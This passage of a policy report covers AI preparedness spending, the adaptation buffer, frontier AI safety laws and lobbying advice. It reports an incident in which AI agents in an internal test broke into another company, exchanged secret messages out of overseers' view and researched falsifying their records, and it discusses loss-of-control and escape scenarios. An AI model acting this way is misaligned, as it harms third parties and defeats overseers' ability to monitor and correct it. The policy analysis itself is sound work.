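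The case for the hotlines and shutdown protocols is stronger than the case for the treaty texts. The hotlines and protocols would be useful during an emergency, and two governments can set them up without agreeing on how to regulate AI. Giving AISI and its counterparts an emergency role is more complicated, because they have the technical staff that a crisis team would need, but AISI's access to models is voluntary. Developers might share less with an institute that could recommend shutting them down, so a government that gives AISI this role may also have to give it a legal right to the information.

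## Public spending that limits the damage

A government's order to shut down an AI system may come too late, or may not reach a copy running abroad. The harm then depends on how well defended the target is, whether staff can work without their computers, and how soon somebody notices a new disease. In September 2026 Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said testing models was "good but clearly insufficient" and countries also had to build up their defences (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*). The UK government announced money for this a month later.

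### The UK package of October 2026

HM Treasury published its plans on 24 October, a few days before the Budget. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) itemised them:

| Item | Amount | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | AI tools to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments |
| Other biosecurity | £65m | Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures |
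| AISI | £120m | Model testing, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70m | AI tools that look for software weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25m fund for British innovators |
| **Security items** | **£415m** | |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m | Investment in British AI companies |
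| Research and procurement | £60m | AI research and government contracts |
| Local partnerships | £30m | AI projects run with regional mayors |
| AI Economics Institute | £23m | Three years of research on AI's economic effects |
| Chip-design academy | £18m | Training |
| Challenge prize | £15m | AI solutions to public policy problems, starting with healthcare |
| **All items** | **£621m** | |

The government gave no overall total, but £621 million is close to the £600 million in press reports. *UK pledges to spend £600m to defend against AI health and security threats* (2026), a Sky News story republished by Black Country Radio, described the whole sum as money to defend the public, although its list included the chip academy and the prize. Only two-thirds of the money is for security. Subtracting AISI's share, which mostly pays for testing, leaves £295 million for limiting damage, slightly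 less than half the total.

The Treasury also promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry. EconoTimes left this out of its total, and it may overlap with the £23 million for the economics institute. The Treasury did not say how many years the security items cover, so the £70 million for the NERV Centre could be for one year or five. Campaigners need to ask which it is before they can judge whether the funding is generous.

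### Finding and fixing software weaknesses

A software weakness does no harm until somebody exploits it, so a defender who finds it first can prevent the attack. AI models have made finding weaknesses much faster, and the British government has tried using them to search its own systems.

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a trial in which teams from nine government organisations spent a month using frontier models to scan government code that was already public. They reported 407 findings. One flaw would have let an outsider run malicious code in the automated system behind a key digital service by posting a specially written comment. The departments fixed every critical weakness and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

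The teams spent £13,000 on model use, or about £32 per finding. That excludes staff time, which probably cost more, because the models produced possible weaknesses far faster than people could check them. One team had a chain of AI agents challenge one another's findings, but a person still reviewed every line. Some of the 407 findings were known problems that other safeguards already covered. Public code was also an easy place to start, because officials had vetted it before publication and could share it with AI companies after little further review. A second phase will extend the work to closed code.

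In October the Cabinet Office said that two pilots had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses and to detect potential threats. It gave no breakdown, but the 407 findings can account for at most about two-fifths of the total. The weaknesses were also only potential ones, and a thousand minor flaws may be less dangerous than one that lets an attacker in. The number of serious weaknesses and how long each went unfixed would be better measures of whether the money had made anyone safer.

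The United States may offer similar help to organisations outside government. Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act in September 2026 after a series of cyberattacks on water facilities. *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026) reports that the bill would authorise $100 million from 2027 to 2031 for a pilot run by CISA. The pilot would give operators of critical infrastructure free use of frontier models and technical help with repairs, with priority for small, rural, public and nonprofit operators. An existing pilot in Texas relies on companies volunteering their services and has no significant budget.

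Gottheimer argued that many communities can't afford the AI needed to scan their systems. Judging by the British figures, skilled people may be scarcer than money for AI. At the pilot's rate of roughly $1,900 per organisation, $20 million a year would pay for a month of scanning at about 10,000 organisations. A water company's control systems would probably cost more to scan than public code, but even at ten times the price, the money would cover 1,000 operators a year. Someone would then have to fix whatever the models found, so campaigners who support the bill should defend its technical help at least as firmly as its free AI. The bill would only authorise the money, which Congress would have to appropriate separately, and it faces the same early-January deadline as the whistleblower bills.

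### Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures

Early detection matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every week, a health service that notices an outbreak three weeks earlier starts its response with an eighth as many cases. Vaccines and treatments then reduce the harm from infections the response fails to stop.

According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the laboratory will be an independent non-profit organisation that builds tools for both jobs. It will work with the public health, animal health and defence science agencies, and with the medicines regulator. The announced backing is "up to £300mn", but two-thirds of this is in-kind support from the AI companies rather than money that could pay for nurses or sewage sampling.

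The laboratory's tools will save lives only if other organisations can act on the results. An AI system may detect an unusual cluster of illness in a day, but a local health team still has to take samples and trace contacts. A model may design a promising vaccine quickly, but researchers need time to test whether it protects people, and factories need time to make it. The £65 million for surveillance and countermeasures is therefore more than a supplement to the laboratory. It is also the part of the initiative that would lose the least value if the AI tools worked less well than hoped.

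### Keeping essential services running

Hospitals and water companies can limit the damage from a successful cyberattack by preparing to work without their computers. A hospital can switch to paper records, and a water company can keep staff who know how to open valves by hand. These measures don't depend on knowing how the attacker got in, so they also work against methods nobody has foreseen.

None of the items in the October package is specifically for maintaining backup capacity, perhaps partly because doing so produces nothing new to announce. Most of the cost is spare equipment and staff time, which an efficient manager will be tempted to cut. Public money can pay a hospital to keep capacity it would otherwise lose, on condition that it runs without its main systems for a day each year to show that the backup works.

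### Support for displaced workers

The £10 million a year for studying jobs could help officials notice early that AI is displacing a particular group, but it won't give displaced people any income. To use invented figures, if AI displaced 100,000 people and the government gave each of them £200 a week for 26 weeks, the bill would be £520 million, almost as much as the whole October package.

A government can decide the spending rules beforehand, even though it can't sensibly set that money aside for an event that may not happen. Income support acts fastest, letting people pay their bills while they look for work. Wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a new job pays less than the old one, helps people who would otherwise wait for a job that no longer exists. Retraining takes longer and is risky if AI may soon do the new job too. A law can also make support grow automatically,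 without a new vote, when unemployment passes a set level, as American unemployment insurance does in some circumstances.

An automatic trigger tied to the national unemployment rate could still miss job losses concentrated in one occupation or region. If AI displaces most translators, the national rate will hardly move, so a trigger based on particular occupations or regions would work better. Payments for people who lose a job also don't help graduates who were never hired. Employers' duties to their staff can reduce the number of people who need public support, but they won't cover those graduates either.

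### The adaptation buffer

Most of this spending takes months or years to have an effect, so it matters how much warning defenders get. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability first appearing in the most advanced models and becoming widely available. During this period, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

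Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed the idea as an alternative to keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. The best model costs more to train each year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A government that wants to keep terrorists from getting a model able to help a novice hack a power grid, for example, would therefore have to watch more and more people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear controls were easier to enforce because weapons need enriched uranium. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones.

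Toner doesn't reject all controls. A government can lengthen the buffer by temporarily delaying a capability's spread, or by forecasting it earlier.

Price data give a rough idea of how a capability spreads. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Suppose a harmful task costs $1 million when a model first manages it. After t years it costs $1 million ÷ 13ᵗ, which reaches $1,000 when:

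t = ln(1,000) ÷ ln(13) ≈ 2.7 years

An attack that only a state or a rich criminal gang could afford would then be within reach of an individual in less than three years. The answer depends heavily on the rate, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year:

| Yearly fall in cost | Basis of the estimate | Time from $1m to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
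| 3.23-fold | One mathematics benchmark, AIME 2024 | 5.9 years |
| 13-fold | Epoch AI's overall figure | 2.7 years |
| 24.5-fold | Another mathematics benchmark, MATH 500 | 2.2 years |
| 1,000-fold | Highest estimate, for some levels of performance | 1 year |

The fall also slows over time. Roodman and Bye put it at 75-fold a year when a score is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the early rate, the first tenfold drop takes about six months, so defenders have less time at the start than the eleven months implied by the average rate.

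A larger problem is that Epoch AI's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, and an attack requires more than those abilities. A biological attack also requires materials and laboratory skill, and the 13-fold annual fall in price doesn't apply to them. Lower prices also leave a developer's safeguards in place, so attackers gain most when the capability reaches open-weight models, whose safeguards they can remove.

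AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured that gap directly. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI doesn't know whether open-weight models will match the unusually large advance two closed models made in April 2026 as quickly. Still, for hacking, four to seven months is a better planning assumption than 2.7 years.

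Results for hacking can't be applied to biology. But Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, and Britain didn't announce its laboratory until 2026.

### Spending that pays even if AI risks prove small

The evidence of harm to the public is mixed so far. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults affected. The tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 177 reported attacks in 2026, up to 17 November, that involved AI or were credibly suspected of involving it, compared with 80 in all of 2025. It counts published reports, so some of the increase may come from journalists and security firms paying more attention. Both findings can be true, since attacks on companies can increase without most people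 noticing.

A finance minister who thinks AI risks may turn out small can still justify much of this spending, because it also helps in other emergencies. Ordinary criminals exploit software weaknesses too, natural diseases cause pandemics, and floods cut off hospitals' computers. Income support is useful in any recession. The cost-benefit test counts the savings from all these events, so the savings from AI-related harm only need to cover the remaining cost. The case is probably strongest for backup operation and disease surveillance. The case for a vaccine against one engineered pathogen, or a tool that only stops rogue AI agents, depends much more on the AI risk being real.

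This argument is easy to apply too broadly, because almost any spending has some use. The chip academy may be worthwhile, for example, but it wouldn't shorten a power cut. Advocates requesting money should also count only the benefits beyond those that existing flood, pandemic and cyber budgets provide.

### Where defence may fall behind

Finding software weaknesses is now faster than fixing them. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity weaknesses that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Mythos model. US senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds warned in November that testing and installing fixes across connected systems can take weeks or months, and they asked for a national effort to shorten the time between finding a weakness and protecting against it (Greig and Smalley, 2026,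 *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*).

More scanning can make little difference if nobody pays for repairs. Suppose a local council learns of 50 weaknesses a month and its staff can fix 20. After six months it has 180 open weaknesses, and a better scanner would only lengthen the list. Rushed repairs can also cause outages. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, linked the November outages at banks, technology companies and airlines to repairs, because some systems didn't come back as expected after upgrades. This strengthens the case for funding backup operation together with repairs.

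Toner admits that the strategy could fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, or if infrastructure operators are too slow to change. Toner is also less confident that adaptation will work against loss of control. Societies have long experience of criminals and terrorists getting better tools, but none of machines more capable than people. Patching and backups would still hinder a rogue system, but a government shouldn't assume it would have time to prepare, because the first system to escape control could be one that nobody outside its developer has seen.

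## How the law turns risk analysis into duties

The developer of a new model is usually the first to learn what it can do, and sometimes nobody else finds out. Most laws on frontier AI therefore make each developer analyse its own risks, publish a plan and keep to it. The route from analysis to penalty has six steps, shown here for biological weapons:

1. The developer identifies a risk, such as a model that helps a novice make a dangerous virus.
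2. It sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability fixed in advance. For this risk, the threshold might be substantial help to somebody with basic scientific training.
3. It tests the model, for example by comparing how far novices get with and without it.
4. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters on questions about viruses and better protection against theft of the model's weights.
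5. It reports serious incidents to a public authority.
6. The authority investigates, and can seek a penalty if the developer broke the rules.

A mistake at an early step weakens all the later ones. If the threshold is vague, for example, no test can show that a model has crossed it, and a regulator has little to enforce.

### Frontier safety policies

The first four steps began as company policy. Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, after working on it with METR. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI policy, later described such policies as "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have a certain safeguard in place. According to Zhang and colleagues, Karnofsky argued that people can agree on such a rule even if they disagree about how soon the danger will arrive.

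When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, for example, it couldn't clearly rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons, so it switched on stricter protections as a precaution. A threshold is probably most useful in doubtful cases like this one, because staff have agreed on what to do before a launch date is at stake.

Companies have been less reliable about writing such policies at all. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies each promised to publish one, but Zhang and colleagues report that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not.

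### Four sets of rules compared

The European Union, California and New York have since written frontier safety policies into law or supporting codes. China regulates generative AI differently.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | China's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training calculations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties above $500m in yearly revenue | Large developers, in nearly the same terms as California | Public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
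| Who sets the threshold | The developer, for four kinds of risk named in the Code | The developer | The developer | Regulators and standards bodies, mostly for content |
| Reporting deadline | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, longer for other harms | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | Hours for larger cyber incidents, with no separate deadline for loss of control |
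| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, rising to $3m for repeat violations | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
| Current force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Main rules since August 2023, with non-binding emergency guidance |

The EU Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to manage serious risks, and signing the Code is one way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance by other means. The Code's four risks are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, sophisticated cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For these, developers that sign must define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might exceed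 the highest tier reached so far. A government could use those estimates to plan.

SB 53 leaves more to the developer. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the law sets no particular standards for a company's plan and only requires the company to explain whether and how it handles catastrophic risks (over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage). But a large developer that breaks its published plan can face a civil penalty, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. This makes voluntary promises legally enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little.

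The EU's penalties are much larger than California's. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of $300 million in the EU. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million (CalMatters, 2025), which that developer takes in within an hour. A company could commit several violations, and a lawsuit may hurt its reputation more than the fine, but the California penalty alone won't change such a company's plans.

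China's regulators come closest to setting the pass mark themselves. Providers of the services in the table must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. A national standard from April 2025 gives numerical criteria for 31 categories of risk, mostly concerning content, discrimination, fair dealing and reliability. Zhang and colleagues want China to also require tests for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, and to make frontier safety policies compulsory. These changes would extend China's existing method to risks that Western governments have left developers to measure.

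### The Hugging Face break-in under each law

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company during an internal test, injured nobody and took a small amount of data. Each set of rules would have treated this differently. The dates below assume that the time limits ran from 20 July, when OpenAI's staff linked the agents to the break-in.

| Rules | Was a report required? | Who would receive it | Latest date |
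|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Possibly | The European Commission's AI Office | 25 July |
| SB 53 | No, according to a state official, though lawyers find the answer unclear | California's Office of Emergency Services | 4 August, if the law applied |
| RAISE Act | No, because it was not yet in force | New York's new AI oversight office | 23 July, had it been in force and applied |
| China's rules | Not from OpenAI, and unclear for a Chinese developer | The local internet regulator | Within hours, if the cyber rules applied |

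California's answer depends on the definition of a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied that definition to the break-in soon after OpenAI admitted responsibility. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, at least bodily injury, so they don't cover the break-in. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

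Arnold and Llerena thought deception was arguable but hard to prove, since nothing public showed that the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's August investigation found agents researching ways to falsify their records, which supplied some of the missing evidence. The testing condition is probably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and did not expect an attack on a real company. The catastrophic risk condition is the hardest to meet, because a small data theft is far less serious than 50 deaths. But OpenAI held back its largest training run afterwards, which would make it harder to argue that the company had learned nothing about serious risk.

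State officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. He spoke before METR published its findings. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

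Even a compulsory report might have told officials little. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, the law requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. None of this would show how OpenAI's monitoring failed, and by 4 August OpenAI had published more than the form requires. A duty to report the events of late May would have been much more useful, because with a 15-day deadline officials would have learned of the agents' secret messages about a month before the break-in.

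Another part of SB 53 might have helped. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But the word "any" weakens this requirement. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only when it assesses a risk, and nothing requires a minimum assessment, the company has a reason to assess less.

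New York's law and a similar one in Illinois define critical safety incidents the same way California's does. If a company repeated the incident in New York in January 2027, it would have a shorter deadline but could argue on the same grounds that it had nothing to report.

A duty to report is most likely to exist in the EU, but it is uncertain there too. OpenAI has signed the Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. However, the AI Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and an unreleased research model took most of the actions. Lawyers could also dispute whether the theft of a few datasets was serious enough. In any case, the Commission couldn't have fined OpenAI for staying silent in July, because its power to do so began in August.

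China's generative AI rules didn't apply because OpenAI doesn't offer its services in mainland China. The rules cover services for the public, so they probably wouldn't apply to a Chinese company's internal test either. A separate rule requires most network operators to report larger cybersecurity incidents within four hours, but the hacked company would have the clearest duty to report.

California sued OpenAI in November under a state law against unfair and unlawful business practices, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The state did not need a reportable incident to sue. The complaint says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. General laws like this one can cover conduct that a specialised AI law misses, but usually only after the damage is done. The federal law against computer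 hacking fits the case less well, because a criminal conviction requires that somebody intended the unauthorised access, and no person told the agents to break in.

Several people now want California to close the gap. State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. It would also have required yearly outside audits and a working off switch, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Arnold and Llerena suggest that loss of control or deception should require a report even without proof of harm, and that regulators should be able to update the list of reportable events. They would also give officials power to investigate, since the first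 report of an incident rarely contains the important details.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Anthropic's experience in autumn 2026 is the best recent test of a threshold that a company wrote and applied itself. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI systems speeding up AI development, which could leave everyone else less time to prepare. The threshold is met if the company observes the speed-up or expects it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

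The episode shows some strengths. Because expected progress counts, Anthropic had to act before the full effect appeared in its current models. The statement also came in a securities filing, where investors can sue over false claims. Without a written threshold, the company could have described the same facts as good news about productivity.

The way Anthropic reached that point shows the weaknesses. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic announced that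 it had met the threshold. Anthropic may have been about to reach that conclusion anyway, but the order of events suggests that a company's own judgment of whether it has met its threshold needs an outside check.

METR's check was incomplete. Anthropic let it see internal data but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, since the threshold is meant to guard against a faster race, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

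A company can also rewrite its policy. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development in February 2026, METR's policy director warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and no clear line triggers a decision. SB 53 makes such changes more visible by requiring a large developer that materially changes its plan to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't stop the company from lowering its standards. A law could prevent that by setting minimum thresholds and letting companies choose stricter ones.

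### Bills in Congress and Parliament

Members of Congress had proposed three broad bills on frontier AI by early December 2026. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
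| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Testing, with no binding federal safety standards | A licence before release | Government safety standards before internal or public use |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would have made the most difference in July. It would require testing before a company used a model internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which would have given Hugging Face a clearer claim for damages. CAISI, the federal testing centre, could require human oversight and limit how fast a developer's models improve. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI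 research.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If Congress passed it in January 2027, developers wouldn't face most of its duties until July 2028. At a hearing on 2 December, Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, asked what use a regulation is if it takes two or three years to write and the technology has changed by then. His objection is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against giving a regulator the power to update them.

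Burlison also wanted to know where existing laws fall short before Congress adds new ones. Johnson reported that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy nonprofit, argued at the hearing that people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and started the runs. On this view, a court doesn't need a theory of rogue AI to ask whether those people took reasonable care. The argument is sound for compensation, but a negligence case begins after an injury and doesn't require a company to report near misses to the government.

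In the United Kingdom, the pending Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend existing cyber rules to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. Regulated organisations would have to give notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and submit a full report within 72. In October the Cabinet Office said it would explore strengthening the bill and the wider regime against loss of control of AI, to protect services such as hospitals and utilities. As drafted, the bill places duties mainly on operators and their suppliers. A hospital might have to report an attack by AI agents, but the company that built the agents would have no matching duty unless Parliament added one.

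### The White House accord and its deadlines

The Trump administration has relied on agreement with the companies. An executive order in June 2026 set up a classified process, run by the National Security Agency, to identify the most capable models. It also set up a period for the government to review those models before release. The order is explicitly voluntary and gives the government no power to license models, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

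The accord of 29 September is voluntary as well. Its six signatories promised controls, audits and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to its text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

On 3 December the White House added dates, after its AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, met the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

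| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an internal safety team, appoint an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards for the controls, and try to convene an independent board committee to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The planned controls are relevant to the July break-in because, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". But the companies have agreed only to hire auditors by the end of December, and no date is set for the audits to finish.

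The legal basis for the deadlines is the companies' consent. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that Trump announced the SI Force in a social media post and that it adopted its charter on 15 October, with 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. A company that has no auditor on 1 January will have broken a promise to the president, but the accord provides no fine. The company could still face legal trouble if it told the public it had kept the promise. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and California's case against OpenAI shows that a state may act against statements about safety in the same way.

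### Pre-emption

A national law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called pre-emption. Companies often prefer one national rule to fifty different state rules, and dangerous models can cause harm across state borders. Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he didn't regret opposing SB 1047, since the federal government was better placed to regulate AI.

People can exaggerate the cost of complying with several state laws. New York's law has nearly the same text as California's SB 53, so a developer can use most of the same paperwork for both. If the federal government adopts reporting rules at least as strict as California's, SB 53 also lets the state accept compliance with them as compliance with its own, so the developer doesn't have to report twice.

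In December 2025 Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and tied some federal funding to the absence of "onerous" state laws, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Zhang and colleagues note that overriding the California and New York laws would still generally take an act of Congress.

Stan reported that September's Senate draft, negotiated by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, would give developers relief from state AI laws in exchange for a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Developers could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model. By contrast, none of the three bills compared above would pre-empt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

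Campaigners lose nothing they already have if a federal law sets a minimum and lets states go further. A bill that overrides state laws needs a closer reading, because its pre-emption clause may cover more subjects than its safety rules do. For example, if Congress overrode every state AI law and regulated only biological and nuclear risks, a company might no longer have to report a loss of control over an AI system to anyone in the United States.

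### Regulatory capture

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law for frontier developers in the second part of his essay on pacing AI development. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That month, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage.

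The charge has a sound economic basis. To use invented figures, if complying with the law cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but 20 per cent for one earning $100 million. A large company could support such a law partly because it would keep smaller rivals out. Leading developers also employ many of the people who know how to design the tests, so they may end up designing the tests they have to pass.

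Supporters of the law can reply that Amodei's plan applies to frontier developers, so a startup building on another company's model would avoid most of the cost. The plan would also let officials block Anthropic's training runs, and the waiting period would hold back whichever company had the strongest model. Companies seeking protection from competitors don't usually ask for such rules. OpenAI's record doesn't fully fit the charge either, since it opposed SB 1047 and asked for tougher rules only after its own agents had caused an incident.

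This reply answers the general objection better than it answers worries about the details. A well-intentioned law can still become a barrier if its duties depend on expensive paperwork or if companies choose their own examiners. The White House accord is vulnerable to the second problem because each signatory hires its own auditor. Lawmakers can reduce the danger by limiting the heaviest duties to the most capable models, having a public body approve the auditors, and paying for enough government experts to question the companies' claims.

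## How to lobby a government

Leading AI companies employ people to influence the laws that govern them. Anybody else can lobby too, and for something as small as an emergency exercise, a few organised people may be enough. The work goes roughly in this order:

1. Choose one decision that somebody can take or refuse. "Take AI risks seriously" is too vague, but "run an AI emergency exercise by October" will do.
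2. Find out who can make that decision, and which official will advise them.
3. Learn when they will make it.
4. Write a one-page request that gives the cost and names an owner, the person who would be responsible for the work.
5. Find supporters in more than one party.
6. Meet the decision-maker or their staff.
7. Follow up, and keep a written record of what they promised.

Preparedness is a good subject to lobby on because politicians can support it without having a view on extinction. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone recommends proposals that also serve a government's other aims, such as crisis preparedness, since an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure would be damaging for any government. Whittlestone adds that the shared benefit has to be genuine.

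A backbench member of Parliament can't order an exercise, but can ask a minister to. In the United States, an agency head may be able to pay for a small exercise from existing funds, while a larger programme needs the congressional subcommittee that writes the agency's budget. The timing depends on the kind of decision:

| Opening | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at a time. It held its last full spending review in June 2025 and planned to repeat it every two years. | The president's proposal is due in early February, members of Congress send requests to the budget committees in spring, and the financial year starts on 1 October. |
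| Bill | Members can propose amendments until the late stages. | The best time is before a committee's "markup", the session in which it amends a bill and votes on it. |
| Consultation | Departments publish a deadline for written responses. | Agencies usually take comments on a proposed rule for 30 to 60 days. |
| Inquiry | Select committees call for evidence, and the government normally replies to their reports within two months. | Committee staff choose witnesses and questions before a hearing, such as the one Senator Hassan has promised for early 2027. |

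*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (leticiagarcia, 2025), by a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI, contains some of the most practical advice on meetings. Most of the parliamentarians had only used chatbots for simple tasks, and few had staff with time to research AI. Many accepted a 45-minute briefing offered in an unsolicited email, though often only after several polite reminders. Meetings with staff were the best place to test an argument, because staff said openly what they didn't understand. At the end of a meeting, it helps to ask for an introduction to a colleague.

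Politicians are usually polite, so a friendly meeting is weak evidence of support. Signing a statement or hosting an event is better evidence. The lobbyist should email the same day to confirm what the politician agreed to do and by when. If nothing happens, a supportive MP can put a written question to the minister, whose answer goes on the public record.

### A model request

This request is for a tabletop exercise, a rehearsal in which decision-makers talk through a simulated emergency. The costs are invented, and a real request would need an estimate from people who run such exercises.

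> To the Cabinet Office minister responsible for resilience: Please commit by 31 March 2027 to holding an AI emergency exercise every year, starting by the end of October 2027. The government is deciding how to respond if AI agents cause serious harm, and an exercise would show whether its plan works before anyone has to rely on it. In the first exercise, agents would escape from an American company's test on a Friday evening and disrupt a British water company. Ministers, the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute, the water company and two AI developers would have to decide who leads, whom to call and what to switch off. The exercise would cost £600,000 a year: £300,000 for staff, £200,000 to design the scenario and £100,000 to run the day and write the report. A named senior official in the Cabinet Office would be responsible for it and, within 60 days of each exercise,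 would publish a list of the weaknesses found, who will fix each one and by when, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Could we have 20 minutes with your office in January?

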